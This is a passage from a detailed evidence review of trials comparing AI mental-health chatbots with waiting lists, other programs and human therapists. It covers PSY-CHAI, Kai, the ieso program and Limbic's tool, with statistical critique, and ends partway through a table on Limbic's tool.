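The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points, but the interval runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's, so the result does not show that they are equally good. The trial analysed 147 people. Kuta had based the minimum group size on an effect of 1.24 SD, which is larger than any effect reported for the programs in this section.

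Many participants also dropped out. Kuta reports follow-up rates of 60% to 65% in all three groups, but elsewhere gives a dropout rate of 66% for ChatMind alone. People who liked AI were more likely to stay. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Kuta suggests that ChatMind's rigid format and the need for a promotional code may have put people off.

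Taken together, the trials show how much a program's apparent benefit depends on its rival.

| Program | Comparator | Weeks | Extra fall in PHQ-9 score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 4 | 3.5 |
| ChatMind | No treatment | 3 | 2.7 |
| Japanese course with AI feedback | Waiting list | 7 | 0.4 |
| Limbic Care | Workbook | 6 | 0.0 |
| Japanese course with AI feedback | Same course without AI | 7 | −0.1 |
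| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 | 0.2 |

The rows are not a fair comparison because the programs and participants differ. Therabot may be better than Limbic Care, or its comparator may have been easier to beat. Finding out would require a trial of Therabot against a workbook or another chatbot.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Two meta-analyses from 2026 cover chatbots that deliver CBT. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, by Gong, Yao and colleagues, pooled almost three times as many trials as Yuan and colleagues did and found larger effects. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms with the chatbot.

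| | Yuan and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10 | 29 |
| Depression after treatment | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.55 (−0.70 to −0.40) |
| Anxiety after treatment | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | −0.26 (−0.37 to −0.14) |
| Depression at follow-up | Not pooled | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.09) |
| Anxiety at follow-up | Not pooled | −0.19 (−0.43 to 0.04) |

Part of the gap in depression may be arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues compared the groups' final scores and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Gong and colleagues compared how much each group had changed. Changes vary less from person to person than scores do, and the relation between the two is

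SD of change = SD of scores × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the correlation between a person's scores before and after treatment. When a trial did not report enough detail, Gong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.85 for depression. The standard deviation of the changes is then only 0.55 times that of the scores. A two-point benefit on a scale with an SD of 5 counts as 0.40 by the first method and 0.73 by the second, though the patients feel exactly the same.

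For anxiety, they assumed a correlation of 0.67, which enlarges an effect by less than a quarter. That is too little to explain the difference between 0.03 and 0.26, so the main reason must lie in the trials themselves. Gong and colleagues included only trials of people with at least mild symptoms at the start. They criticise an earlier review for including two trials whose participants had not shown symptoms, one of women around childbirth and one of young adults in Malawi. Both are among the ten trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled, and they contributed 639 of the 1,301 participants. People who are not anxious have little room to improve, so including them pulls the average effect towards zero. However, Yuan and colleagues list the women as clinically diagnosed.

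Gong and colleagues found larger average effects, but these are no more reliable. They rate the certainty of their evidence as low or very low, mainly because of bias and because results vary so much between trials. For depression, their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −1.23 to 0.13. A service that adopted one of these chatbots could therefore see a very large benefit or none at all.

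The averages also mix different technologies. Eight of the ten chatbots in Yuan and colleagues' analysis selected their replies from a prepared set. The other two generated their replies, and their trials had 331 participants in total. The analysis includes neither Therabot nor Limbic Care. The figure of −0.40 therefore mainly reflects older programs and is not an estimate of a language model's effect.

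Gong and colleagues recommend that developers replace rigid scripts with language models to keep users interested. Du and colleagues' estimate for language models was too imprecise to rank them against rule-based programs, so it is unknown whether this change would also improve symptoms.

A direct comparison would avoid the problem of trials having different control groups. Woebot's developers ran one in October 2023. *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, the registry record for Therabot's trial, lists that trial as starting five months later. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes the Woebot trial, which randomly assigned 160 people to Woebot with generative AI or to the rule-based version. Neither participants nor researchers knew who had which. The trial lasted two weeks and focused on safety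 and user experience. With about 80 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in symptoms only if that difference was at least 0.44 SD. An 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.14 between Du and colleagues' two averages would require about 800 people per group.

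## Randomized trials against human counsellors

Trials that randomly assign people to an AI or a human counsellor are still rare, and their human counsellors range from undergraduates to licensed clinical psychologists. The most carefully designed is PSY-CHAI, a Swedish trial that tested whether a program can replace the human guide who gives feedback in an online CBT course for social anxiety.

### PSY-CHAI's six groups

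In a trial published in October 2026, Hlynsson and colleagues randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups, five of which took the same nine-week course.

| Who wrote the feedback | What participants heard about the writer | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI | An AI | 44 |
| AI | A human therapist | 44 |
| Human therapist | A human therapist | 45 |
| Human therapist | An AI | 43 |
| Nobody (self-help) | – | 44 |
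| Nobody (waiting list, no course) | – | 43 |

People in the four feedback groups handed in their exercises and got a written reply about once a week. According to the ISRCTN record, each reply was about 200 to 350 words long. The AI drew on the course manual, the participant's weekly SPIN scores, and their earlier homework and messages. The researchers instructed it to match the style and clinical content of human feedback, and the psychologist who checked its drafts did not change any of them.

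Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback. Ten were psychology students in the final semester of their clinical training, and three were licensed psychologists. They knew that some participants would be told an AI had written this feedback, but they didn't know which participants. The paper reports one average for all 13 therapists and doesn't account for differences between them, so its intervals are probably a little too narrow.

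The model that gave the AI group feedback also changed. The team used an OpenAI model that the paper calls o4 for the first weeks and GPT-5.1 after that, and reports no comparison between the two.

### Why the main result is inconclusive

Social anxiety scores on the SPIN fell from about 40 points to the 20s with either kind of feedback. After treatment, the AI group scored 1.15 points worse than the human group, with a 95% interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The non-inferiority margin was 0.30 SD, or 3.32 points. The interval extends past this margin and includes zero, so the trial showed neither that AI feedback was non-inferior nor that it was worse.

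The trial was unlikely to give a clear answer. With an interval this wide, the AI group would have had to finish about 1.4 points better than the human group to pass. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good, that would happen only about 28% of the time. The reported power of 50% to 60% is about right for 88 people per group with complete data, but only 48 in each group filled in the final questionnaire.

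The team planned to recruit 480 people but stopped early, and the paper does not explain why. The registry entry of 9 April 2026 still listed the target of 480 and a closing date of 30 May, but recruitment ended in April. According to the paper, the team set the margin beforehand, but the study was registered too late to confirm this. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the study in March 2025, so publishing that application could show whether it already included the margin.

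With so many scores missing, the size of the gap depends on the method of analysis.

| Analysis | AI group's disadvantage in SPIN points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Everyone, using all weekly scores | 1.15 (−3.62 to 5.91) |
| Only people with a final score, adjusted for starting score | 3.12 (−1.24 to 7.48) |
| Everyone, Bayesian version | 1.07 (−3.73 to 5.75) |

Among people who completed the final questionnaire, the AI group averaged 28.2 and the human group 24.2, a gap of four points. Part of that gap existed before treatment, so adjusting for starting scores reduces it to 3.12. The main analysis also uses the weekly scores of people who later dropped out, and in effect assumes that they continued like similar people who stayed. This is usually the better method, but it can mislead if people left for reasons not reflected in their earlier scores.

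A Bayesian analysis, which assigns a probability to each possible size of the true difference, gave a 79% probability that the two kinds of feedback differed by less than the margin, 17% that AI feedback was worse by more than the margin, and 4% that it was better by more than the margin. The probability that AI feedback is non-inferior is therefore about 83%, which is encouraging but below the roughly 97.5% needed to pass a conventional non-inferiority test.

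Hlynsson's team plans a larger study. At the same dropout rate, an 80% chance of success would require randomizing about 360 people to each kind of feedback if the two are equally good, or about 850 to each if AI feedback is 1.15 points worse. Keeping more people in the trial would be a cheaper way to reduce the uncertainty than recruiting so many more.

### The university's account

Stockholm University's press announcement, *AI or human?* (2026), reports that social anxiety "decreased almost equally" with AI and human feedback, with final scores of about 28 for the AI group and 26 for the therapist group. The paper's table gives 28.2 and 24.2, a gap twice as large. The 26 may be a mix-up with the average for all four feedback groups, which was 26.2.

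The announcement says that 13 therapists wrote the human feedback but not that ten of them were students. It also omits the dropout and the self-help group's result. It does make clear that the AI never worked alone. Professor Per Carlbring, who was responsible for the trial, says in the announcement that "we have not shown that AI can replace psychologists" and that the next question is whether a psychologist who reviews AI drafts could help more patients. That depends partly on how long a review takes, which the paper does not report. Therapists spend about 20 minutes per patient each week writing feedback themselves. The paper discloses that Carlbring has received honoraria from OpenAI within the past three years.

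### Whether the feedback helped at all

The course itself clearly worked, as people in the five treatment groups finished on average 13.64 points (1.23 SD) better off than those on the waiting list. The waiting list's average score hardly changed, whereas in the trial of Anna and Judith, social anxiety fell by about half an SD on the waiting list.

Feedback, however, made no detectable difference. The four feedback groups together finished 0.96 points worse than the self-help group (*d* = 0.09), with an interval from 4.69 points better to 6.60 points worse. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that feedback would improve scores by 0.46 SD, or about 5.1 points. That improvement lies just outside the interval, so feedback probably helped less than they expected, if it helped at all. The estimate is fragile because only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group gave a final score.

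Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the trial's assay sensitivity in doubt. The AI could meet the non-inferiority margin even if it lost about two thirds of the expected benefit, or all of it if the real benefit is below 3.3 points.

Feedback may still help keep people in treatment. In the feedback groups, 55% gave a final score, compared with 45% in the self-help group, though this gap could easily be due to chance. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis of text-based online treatment, in which human support was slightly better than technological support at reducing symptoms and keeping people in treatment.

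The small role of feedback also makes the trial a weaker test of clinical experience. If hundreds of words a week from a therapist barely affect the outcome, whether a student or a psychologist writes them is unlikely to make a detectable difference. To test an AI against clinical experience, a team would need a treatment whose outcome depends more on the clinician.

### What participants believed

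Before the trial, 349 applicants rated how credible the treatment would be with human feedback and with AI feedback. The human version averaged 35 points and the AI version 30, and 74% of applicants rated the human version higher. The study's advertising mentioned AI, so the general public may be even more sceptical than these volunteers.

The results did not reflect those expectations. People told that an AI was writing finished 0.73 points better than those told it was a human, with an interval from 5.52 better to 4.06 worse. The label also had no detectable effect on the therapeutic alliance. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial in other circumstances where a label had a large effect. Patients with social anxiety all took the same antidepressant, but those who believed it was a placebo with side effects responded less than a third as often.

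One reason for the difference may be that many participants did not believe what they were told. At the end, they rated how likely it was that a human had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A human wrote** | 58 | 30 |
| **An AI wrote** | 35 | 22 |

The label shifted people's beliefs by about 20 points on average. But people who received AI feedback under a human label still leaned towards thinking that an AI had written it, and even those with a real therapist and a truthful label were unsure. The trial mostly compared people who strongly suspected an AI with people who suspected one less, so it provides little evidence about patients who are confident that a person is writing to them. The researchers also asked people who they thought had written the feedback only after treatment, when they may have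 based their guess on how well it had gone.

For a health service, the most useful comparison is between honestly labelled AI feedback and honestly labelled human feedback. The paper does not report this difference directly, but it equals the effect of the writer (1.11 points worse with AI in this analysis) plus the effect of the label (0.73 points better with the AI label). The estimated result is 0.38 points worse with AI, but the interval, from roughly 6 points better to 7 points worse, is far too wide to guide a decision.

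### Undergraduates presented as a chatbot

In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 90 young adults in China to a chatbot, a peer counsellor or no treatment. Both treatments consisted of two one-hour text sessions a week for four weeks, with no fixed session plans. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and received written instructions based on CBT and some background on each participant.

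The peer counsellors were undergraduates in psychology and psychiatry. Thirty began a three-month training course, practising first on a chatbot playing a client and then on people acting as patients. The team selected the best ten, and a professional with more than ten years' experience of psychotherapy supervised them. All participants in treatment were told that their counsellor was an AI, so the students also learned to imitate an AI's way of writing. Telling everyone the same thing removes the bias that different labels would cause, but it introduces another because the students had to hold back some of the spontaneity that might make a human counsellor better.

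| Group | Average GAD-7 score at start | Fall after 2 weeks | Fall after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 7.97 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Peer counsellor | 9.17 | 1.40 | 3.57 |
| No treatment | 8.77 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

In the main analysis, neither treatment did significantly better than no treatment. The chatbot's users improved only in the first two weeks, while the students' clients kept improving. However, the students' clients started with more anxiety and so had more room to improve. Based on these averages, the two groups finished at almost the same level, about 6.0 and 5.6.

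Whether the students' counselling beat no treatment depended on how the researchers handled three dropouts, apparently all from the students' group. Among the 87 participants who finished, the students' clients were significantly less anxious than the untreated group (*p* = 0.009). When the researchers included the dropouts and assumed their anxiety had not changed, the average fall in anxiety shrank from 3.96 points to 3.57 and the advantage was no longer significant (*p* = 0.091). The first submitted manuscript excluded the dropouts. In *Review Reports*, the paper's published peer reviews, Cordos pointed out that the intention-to-treat analysis was missing, and the researchers then made it their main result.

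Participants' own opinions differed more clearly. On a scale from 15 to 75, they rated the benefit of treatment at 63.7 with a student and 54.0 with the chatbot, a gap of almost one standard deviation. Prejudice against AI cannot explain the gap, because both groups believed they were talking to an AI. In interviews, the students' clients often complained about slow replies. The chatbot's users never did, though they complained that it was formulaic. People evidently valued something in the students' messages enough to put up with the wait. But the model was years out of date when the paper appeared, so the gap may not hold for current programs.

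The paper's dates are inconsistent. It states that the trial ran from August to October 2024, but also that the researchers settled their criteria for selecting these 90 people in April 2024, after collecting the data for a larger project but before looking at the outcomes. If the sessions took place between August and October, the data did not yet exist in April. The chatbot was a version from October 2023, so the sessions might have taken place earlier than stated.

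The order matters because researchers who choose participants after a trial can, even unintentionally, choose those who produce a more interesting result. The paper also describes recruiting 90 eligible people and randomizing them in the usual way, and it is hard to see how a selection made afterwards produced three groups of exactly 30. An anonymous reviewer, whose report appears alongside Cordos's, called the risk of selection bias high and impossible to quantify. Huang and colleagues now describe the study as exploratory, and it is best to treat it that way.

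### One conversation with a nurse

Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, tested a much briefer form of help. They recruited 124 parents through schools in Hong Kong during the pandemic and assigned half to a chatbot and half to a nurse hotline. The chatbot's database covered COVID-19 vaccination, government regulations and healthcare procedures, so neither service offered a course of therapy. The developers had also built a version of the software to help nurses answer enquiries, but it is unclear from the paper whether the nurses in the trial used it.

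PHQ-9 scores fell by 1.5 points with the chatbot and 0.7 with the nurses, and GAD-7 scores fell by 1.3 and 0.3 points respectively. Only the reductions in the chatbot group were statistically significant. The differences between the groups were not significant, so these results do not show that the chatbot worked better. The paper concludes that the two services were "comparable".

By the usual arithmetic, the chatbot would even pass a non-inferiority test. After adjustment for starting scores, its users finished 0.9 points lower on the PHQ-9, with an interval from about 2.2 points lower to 0.4 higher. A margin of 1.5 points would be more than enough. Yet the trial could hardly have detected a good treatment:

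- Participants averaged about 5 on both scales, well below the clinical cut-offs, so most had little to recover from.
- They answered the second questionnaire straight after the conversation, or after reminders. The PHQ-9 asks about the previous two weeks, nearly all of which came before the conversation.
- Everyone in the chatbot group completed the second questionnaire, but 21 of the 62 people in the nurse group did not, and the analysis left them out.

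Chen and colleagues also cite a trial in which ChatGPT-3.5 and education by nurses did not differ in how much they reduced anxiety before surgery. Both studies are about informing and reassuring people, which is part of a nurse's job but different from treating depression.

### Group therapy led by a psychologist

The largest trial used better-qualified clinicians and a full course of treatment. It randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller details of what appears to be the same trial, but with 977 students.

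Kai works through WhatsApp or iMessage and mixes open conversation with exercises from CBT and other therapies. Software screened the messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed the conversations it flagged. The group therapy used many of the same methods in weekly 90-minute sessions led by a licensed clinical psychologist. Both treatments lasted 12 weeks.

| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
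|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 score at start | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| GAD-7 score after 12 weeks | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| PHQ-9 score at start | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
| PHQ-9 score after 12 weeks | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |

Kai's users did 2.10 points better on anxiety than people in group therapy (interval 1.60 to 2.59), but their own scores fell by only 0.91 points. More than half of the advantage came from anxiety rising in the therapy groups, by as much as it rose on the waiting list. Of the students who started above the clinical cut-off for anxiety, 57% dropped below it with Kai, 10% with group therapy and 7% on the waiting list.

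The depression results are more informative because group therapy did work on this measure. Its members finished 1.25 points better off than people on the waiting list (interval 0.61 to 1.90), mainly because those on the waiting list got worse. Kai's users finished another 0.65 points better off than the therapy groups (0.01 to 1.30). This difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for testing several outcomes, but the interval makes it unlikely that Kai was worse than group therapy. Three months later, Kai's users still had less anxiety than people in the therapy groups, but their depression scores no longer clearly differed.

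This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can do as well as a group course led by a qualified clinician, but it is much weaker evidence about individual therapy. With about 20 people in a group, a 90-minute session leaves four and a half minutes for each of them. Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week in a conversation entirely about them, at whatever time they chose. An experienced psychologist could do far more for one student in an hour than for each of 20 students in 90 minutes. Shoshani and colleagues accept that the difference may reflect access and personal attention as much as the content of the treatment.

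Participants knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms, which could have biased the results towards an app they enjoyed. Data collection began on 10 April 2025, a month before the trial was registered on 12 May, although the paper calls it pre-registered. By the three-month follow-up, 36% of participants had stopped responding.

News coverage simplified the result in different ways. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reported that students responded better to the AI than to in-person group therapy, which is accurate for anxiety. ConsultantLive's headline, *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, makes group therapy sound like a standard the AI had to reach, but students on the waiting list did as well on anxiety as those in group therapy.

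### Full courses with qualified therapists

*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a scoping review, describes an older trial in which four weeks of Woebot were non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group. The evidence was the two groups' average depression scores and how many people still had raised scores. The review found no effect size or significance test, so "non-inferior" means only that the averages looked similar.

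Before chatbots, researchers had compared online courses with therapists. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis, co-authored by Carlbring and Andersson, in which guided internet CBT worked as well as face-to-face therapy for a range of mental and physical conditions. But a human therapist supported the patients in those trials, so the finding does not transfer to a program used without a therapist.

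One registered trial, which tests the Chinese chatbot Emohaa in young adults with emotional distress, comes closer to the comparison most people have in mind. According to Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Intervention and Individual Psychological Counseling on Emotional Distress*, the plan was to randomize 222 people to the chatbot, traditional counselling or a waiting list, and the trial is complete. Certified psychotherapists provide the counselling, one client at a time, according to Biotech Hunter's copy, which has the same title.

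The trial is small for a test of non-inferiority. With 74 people per group and no dropout, it has an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority only if the margin is at least 0.46 SD, about 1.5 times the margin in PSY-CHAI. The published report will also need to describe the psychotherapists' experience.

### The ethics of misleading patients

In two of these trials, researchers deliberately misled people who had come for help. Whether the scientific purpose justifies the deception depends on what participants agreed to, how it might harm them and what they are told afterwards.

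PSY-CHAI's participants acknowledged before enrolling that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. Huang and colleagues describe informed consent but no such warning. Their recruitment posters advertised an "AI psychotherapy experience", and staff asked participants to save any questions about the system until the end. Warning participants respects them more, but it also makes them more suspicious. This may be one reason PSY-CHAI's participants doubted their labels, whereas nobody in the Chinese peer-counsellor group voiced suspicion unprompted.

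The trials also differed in debriefing. Huang's team debriefed all participants and explained that some of the "AI" counsellors had been students. Hlynsson's team offered to reveal the source to anyone who wanted to know, and only about 20% did. The public summary in their registry entry says that anyone who received false information "is told the truth after treatment", but the technical description says that debriefing is "on demand".

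In practice, participants were debriefed only if they asked. The trial misled 87 people, and if they asked as often as everyone else, about 70 of them still believe something false about who helped them. Someone can reasonably prefer not to know, but a person who trusts what the researchers said has no particular reason to ask, so declining the offer is weak evidence that they chose not to know. A better procedure would be to tell everyone that some participants had received false information, then let each person decide whether to find out more.

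The possible harm from the deception depends on whether AI feedback is presented as human or human feedback as AI. In the Stockholm University announcement, Carlbring says some people who got AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well, and that the therapist had chosen the right profession. For someone who fears other people's judgement, that may have been an important experience, and learning that a program wrote the feedback could spoil it. For this reason, the team had a psychologist available during debriefings.

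Misleading people into thinking a human counsellor is an AI puts their privacy at risk. In the Chinese trial, people in the peer-counsellor group said they felt less stigma and worried less about privacy because they thought they were talking to an AI. They were actually confiding in undergraduates, and most of the participants were students too. They had agreed to let researchers export their chats, so they knew somebody might read them later, but they didn't know another student was reading them in real time.

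Researchers can sometimes avoid lying, as So and colleagues did by mentioning only "the latest technology". Researchers who use such wording cannot measure the effect of a label, but they can still compare two kinds of message. If deception is necessary, the consent form should cover every kind of writer and reader a participant might get, including a commercial AI model, whatever label they later receive. Staff should end the deception immediately if someone in danger needs to know they are talking to a person.

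### The trials compared

| Trial | Human comparator and experience | Dose | People randomized | How independently the AI worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSY-CHAI (Hlynsson and colleagues) | 10 final-semester students and 3 licensed psychologists, writing feedback | About one message a week for 9 weeks, plus an online course | 263 in six groups | A psychologist approved every message | Non-inferiority not shown; feedback did not beat self-help |
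| Huang and colleagues | 10 trained undergraduates imitating an AI | 8 one-hour text sessions over 4 weeks | 90 in three groups | Live replies, with staff monitoring the chats | Neither treatment beat no treatment in the main analysis |
| Chen and colleagues | Hotline nurses, experience not stated | One contact | 124 in two groups | Live replies | No significant difference, in people with few symptoms |
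| Kai (Shoshani and colleagues) | Licensed clinical psychologists leading groups of about 20, years of practice not stated | 12 weekly sessions of 90 minutes, or 12 weeks of open access to Kai | 995 in three groups | Live replies, with clinicians reviewing flagged chats | Kai better for anxiety, where group therapy did not beat waiting; no clear difference for depression |
| Emohaa (Tundra Space) | Certified psychotherapists seeing clients individually, years of practice not stated | Individual counselling sessions, or use of the chatbot | 222 planned in three groups | Not stated | Registered as complete |

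## Comparisons with patients in ordinary services

Randomizing patients between an AI counsellor and a therapist is slow and expensive. A quicker method is to give everyone in the study the AI counsellor and compare their results with a health service's records of similar patients, who form an external comparator. Nobody assigned these patients to a treatment for the study, and they may have finished therapy years before it began. England suits this method because NHS Talking Therapies patients fill in the same questionnaires at every session.

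NICE's *Methods for real-world studies of comparative effects* prefers randomized trials but accepts other evidence where trials are missing or poor. It asks researchers to imitate the trial they would ideally have run by specifying who is eligible, what each group receives, when follow-up starts and which outcomes count. The comparison patients should ideally come from the same period, health system and type of clinic. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, has drafted a guideline for companies planning trials of this kind (MHRA, 2025).

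Comparisons with patients in ordinary services can produce badly wrong results. NICE cites hormone replacement therapy, where a large randomized trial contradicted earlier observational studies by finding that starting treatment raised the risk of heart disease in postmenopausal women.

### Matching similar patients

Patients who use an AI counsellor may differ from therapy patients before either group starts. Researchers usually address this by matching patients in the two groups on a propensity score. *An Introduction to Propensity Score Methods for Reducing the Effects of Confounding* (Austin, 2011) defines this score as a person's probability of receiving the treatment, given what researchers recorded about them beforehand.

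Suppose a study has three AI users and the records of five therapy patients. Researchers put all eight into a statistical model that predicts who was in the AI group. In this invented case, it gives

log-odds of being in the AI group = 4 − 0.2 × GAD-7 score − 0.05 × age

Anna is 30 and scores 10, so her log-odds are 4 − 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which converts to a probability of 0.62. Researchers then pair each AI user with the therapy patient whose probability is closest, and compare how far each person's anxiety fell.

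| AI user (GAD-7, age) | Fall in GAD-7 | Matched therapy patient (GAD-7, age) | Fall in GAD-7 | Probability for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (10, 30) | 5 | Paul (11, 26) | 6 | 0.62 |
| Ben (14, 44) | 7 | Nina (15, 40) | 6 | 0.27 |
| Cara (16, 26) | 6 | Rosa (14, 34) | 9 | 0.38 |

The other two therapy patients, Sam (19, 60) and Tess (18, 52), have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.10 and match nobody. Their scores fell by 11 and 10 points. Matching reduces therapy's apparent advantage over the AI from 2.4 points (8.4 against 6) to one point. Most of the original gap arose because Sam and Tess started with severe anxiety, so their scores had further to fall.

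Cara and Rosa have the same probability but are not much alike. Matching is meant to make the groups similar on average, and here both have an average GAD-7 score of 13.3 and an average age of 33. Simple matching uses the closest patient available, however distant. Austin recommends setting a maximum distance and leaving out anyone who has no match within it.

Researchers can match patients only on recorded information. Austin calls the crucial assumption "no unmeasured confounders", meaning that researchers have measured everything that affects both who gets the treatment and how well they do. Anna volunteered for a study and was willing to confide in an app. Paul might have refused both, and his file would not show it. If the people who volunteer are also the ones who do their exercises, researchers will mistake the effects of their motivation for effects of the AI.

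### The ieso study

The fullest study of this kind, *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), comes from ieso Digital Health, a company that provides CBT to NHS patients through live typed conversation. The researchers gave 299 UK adults with generalised anxiety a smartphone program to complete within nine weeks. About 30% had been due to receive ieso's typed therapy, and the rest answered advertisements or emails.

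The program had six modules of videos, exercises and conversation. Its software interpreted what participants typed and mostly chose replies that clinicians had written, generating its own text only in specific places. The results are weak evidence about AI counsellors that generate all their replies. Participants also had a good deal of human help. A clinician assessed each participant beforehand, research coordinators phoned every two weeks, and participants could ask to see a clinician at any point.

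Palmer's team matched participants with three groups of NHS patients on starting anxiety, starting depression, age and whether they had a long-term physical illness. The first group had been referred to ieso but had not started treatment. The second received typed CBT from ieso in 2022 and 2023, and the third received face-to-face therapy from an NHS trust in Dorset between 2017 and 2021. The paper describes the therapists who provided typed CBT as qualified but does not give years of experience for them or the face-to-face therapists.

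In the table, a positive difference means that the program did worse.

| | Fall in GAD-7, everyone | Difference from program (95% interval) | Fall in GAD-7, completers | Difference from program (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ieso program | 5.4 | – | 7.4 | – |
| Typed CBT | 6.6 | 1.2 (0.4 to 2.0) | 7.5 | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) |
| Face-to-face CBT | 6.0 | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | 6.4 | −1.0 (−1.9 to −0.1) |
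| Waiting | 1.9 | −3.5 (−4.4 to −2.7) | 1.9 | −5.5 (−6.4 to −4.5) |

The non-inferiority margin was 1.8 points. In the intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone randomised, the program met this margin against face-to-face CBT but not against typed CBT, the comparator that most resembles it. The confidence interval for the comparison with typed CBT also excludes zero, so the program did worse than typed CBT, although the paper describes the non-inferiority result as "approaching significance" (*p* = 0.06).

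The 1.8-point margin is defensible. It is slightly wider than the 1.5-point difference that patients notice on the GAD-7, but the face-to-face result would also have met a 1.5-point margin. Typed CBT outperformed a waiting list by 4.7 points, so a program that did 1.8 points worse than typed CBT would keep about 60% of the benefit, though waiting-list comparisons tend to exaggerate that benefit.

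Among completers, the program met the margin against both kinds of therapy, but the definition of "completer" differed between groups. Program completers were the 169 people who had finished three modules, begun the fourth and answered the final questionnaires. Typed CBT completers were patients whose therapist had recorded a completed treatment. The Dorset records had no such code, so the team counted anyone who had between two and 12 sessions. Two sessions are far short of a full course of CBT, and including people who left that early may explain the program's one-point lead.

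Other differences put the program at a disadvantage. Patients who recovered after a few sessions of human therapy could count as completers, but people who recovered early and stopped using the program could not. The intention-to-treat analysis included everyone who enrolled in the program, even the 15 who never reached its first questionnaire, but only therapy patients who had started treatment.

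Depression improved less, and the program's result was not significantly better than waiting. PHQ-9 scores fell by 1.6 points with the program, 2.7 with face-to-face CBT and 3.3 with typed CBT. The program was designed for anxiety, and the team had excluded people with PHQ-9 scores of 16 or more. Among the 210 people who answered at follow-up, the improvement in anxiety lasted for the one month measured.

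Clinicians spent an average of 97 minutes with each participant, two thirds of it on the initial assessment. Palmer and colleagues put the total at about a quarter of the time for a typical course of treatment for generalised anxiety in the UK, and an eighth of the global average. The total excludes the coordinators' fortnightly calls and any work clinicians did outside appointments, so the real saving in staff time is smaller.

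The team recorded one migraine and two cases of insomnia, but no serious adverse events. Ten software faults affected seven people, one of whom withdrew. Clinicians withdrew another ten participants because the program did not suit them or they turned out to be ineligible. By the rule of three, finding no serious events among 299 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, and this group had already been screened for risk. The paper gives no comparable record of harm for the matched patients, so it cannot show whether the program was safer than therapy.

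ieso built the program, paid for the study, supplied two of the three comparison groups and employed nearly all of the researchers. They registered the study and wrote the analysis plan before the final analysis, which limits how far they could adjust the comparison to suit the result.

### What "non-inferior" means without randomization

A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for systematic differences between the groups. Unlike randomization, matching can leave such differences in place no matter how many patients the researchers add.

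The ieso groups differed on at least one unmatched characteristic, which was how much their problems disrupted work and social life. On a scale measuring this, the program's users started at 14.9 and the typed-CBT patients at 10.8. It is unclear which group this favoured, because people with more disruption have more room to improve but may be harder to treat. Program users could also earn up to £60 in vouchers, partly for completing modules.

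A small unmeasured difference between the groups could overturn the result of the comparison with face-to-face therapy. The interval's upper end, 1.4, is only 0.4 points inside the margin. Suppose people keen on self-help improve by two points more than others in any treatment, and make up 80% of the program's users but 60% of the therapy patients. The program's result would then be 0.4 points too good (0.2 × 2), and correcting this would move the upper end to the margin.

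The same reasoning applies to the program's poor result against typed CBT. Participants referred for typed therapy could leave and start it immediately, which probably increased dropout. The study does have some assay sensitivity, since both therapy groups improved far more than the waiting patients. Palmer and colleagues accept that a randomized trial is still needed.

### Limbic's tool in NHS group therapy

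Limbic tested a different use of AI in five NHS Talking Therapies services. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) reports on 244 patients in 11 online CBT groups, which usually met for six sessions. Clinicians led the groups and set exercises to do between sessions. Patients could do these on worksheets or in Limbic's app, which ran on GPT-4 at the time.

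Therapists offered every patient the app at the first session. The 150 patients who installed and used it became the intervention group, and the 94 who did not became the control group.

| Outcome | App users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Sessions attended | 1.65 more |
| Share of sessions missed | 15 percentage points lower |
| Dropout | 23 points lower |
| Reliable improvement | 21 points higher |
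| Recovery | 25 points higher |
| Recovery that was also a reliable improvement | 21 points higher |

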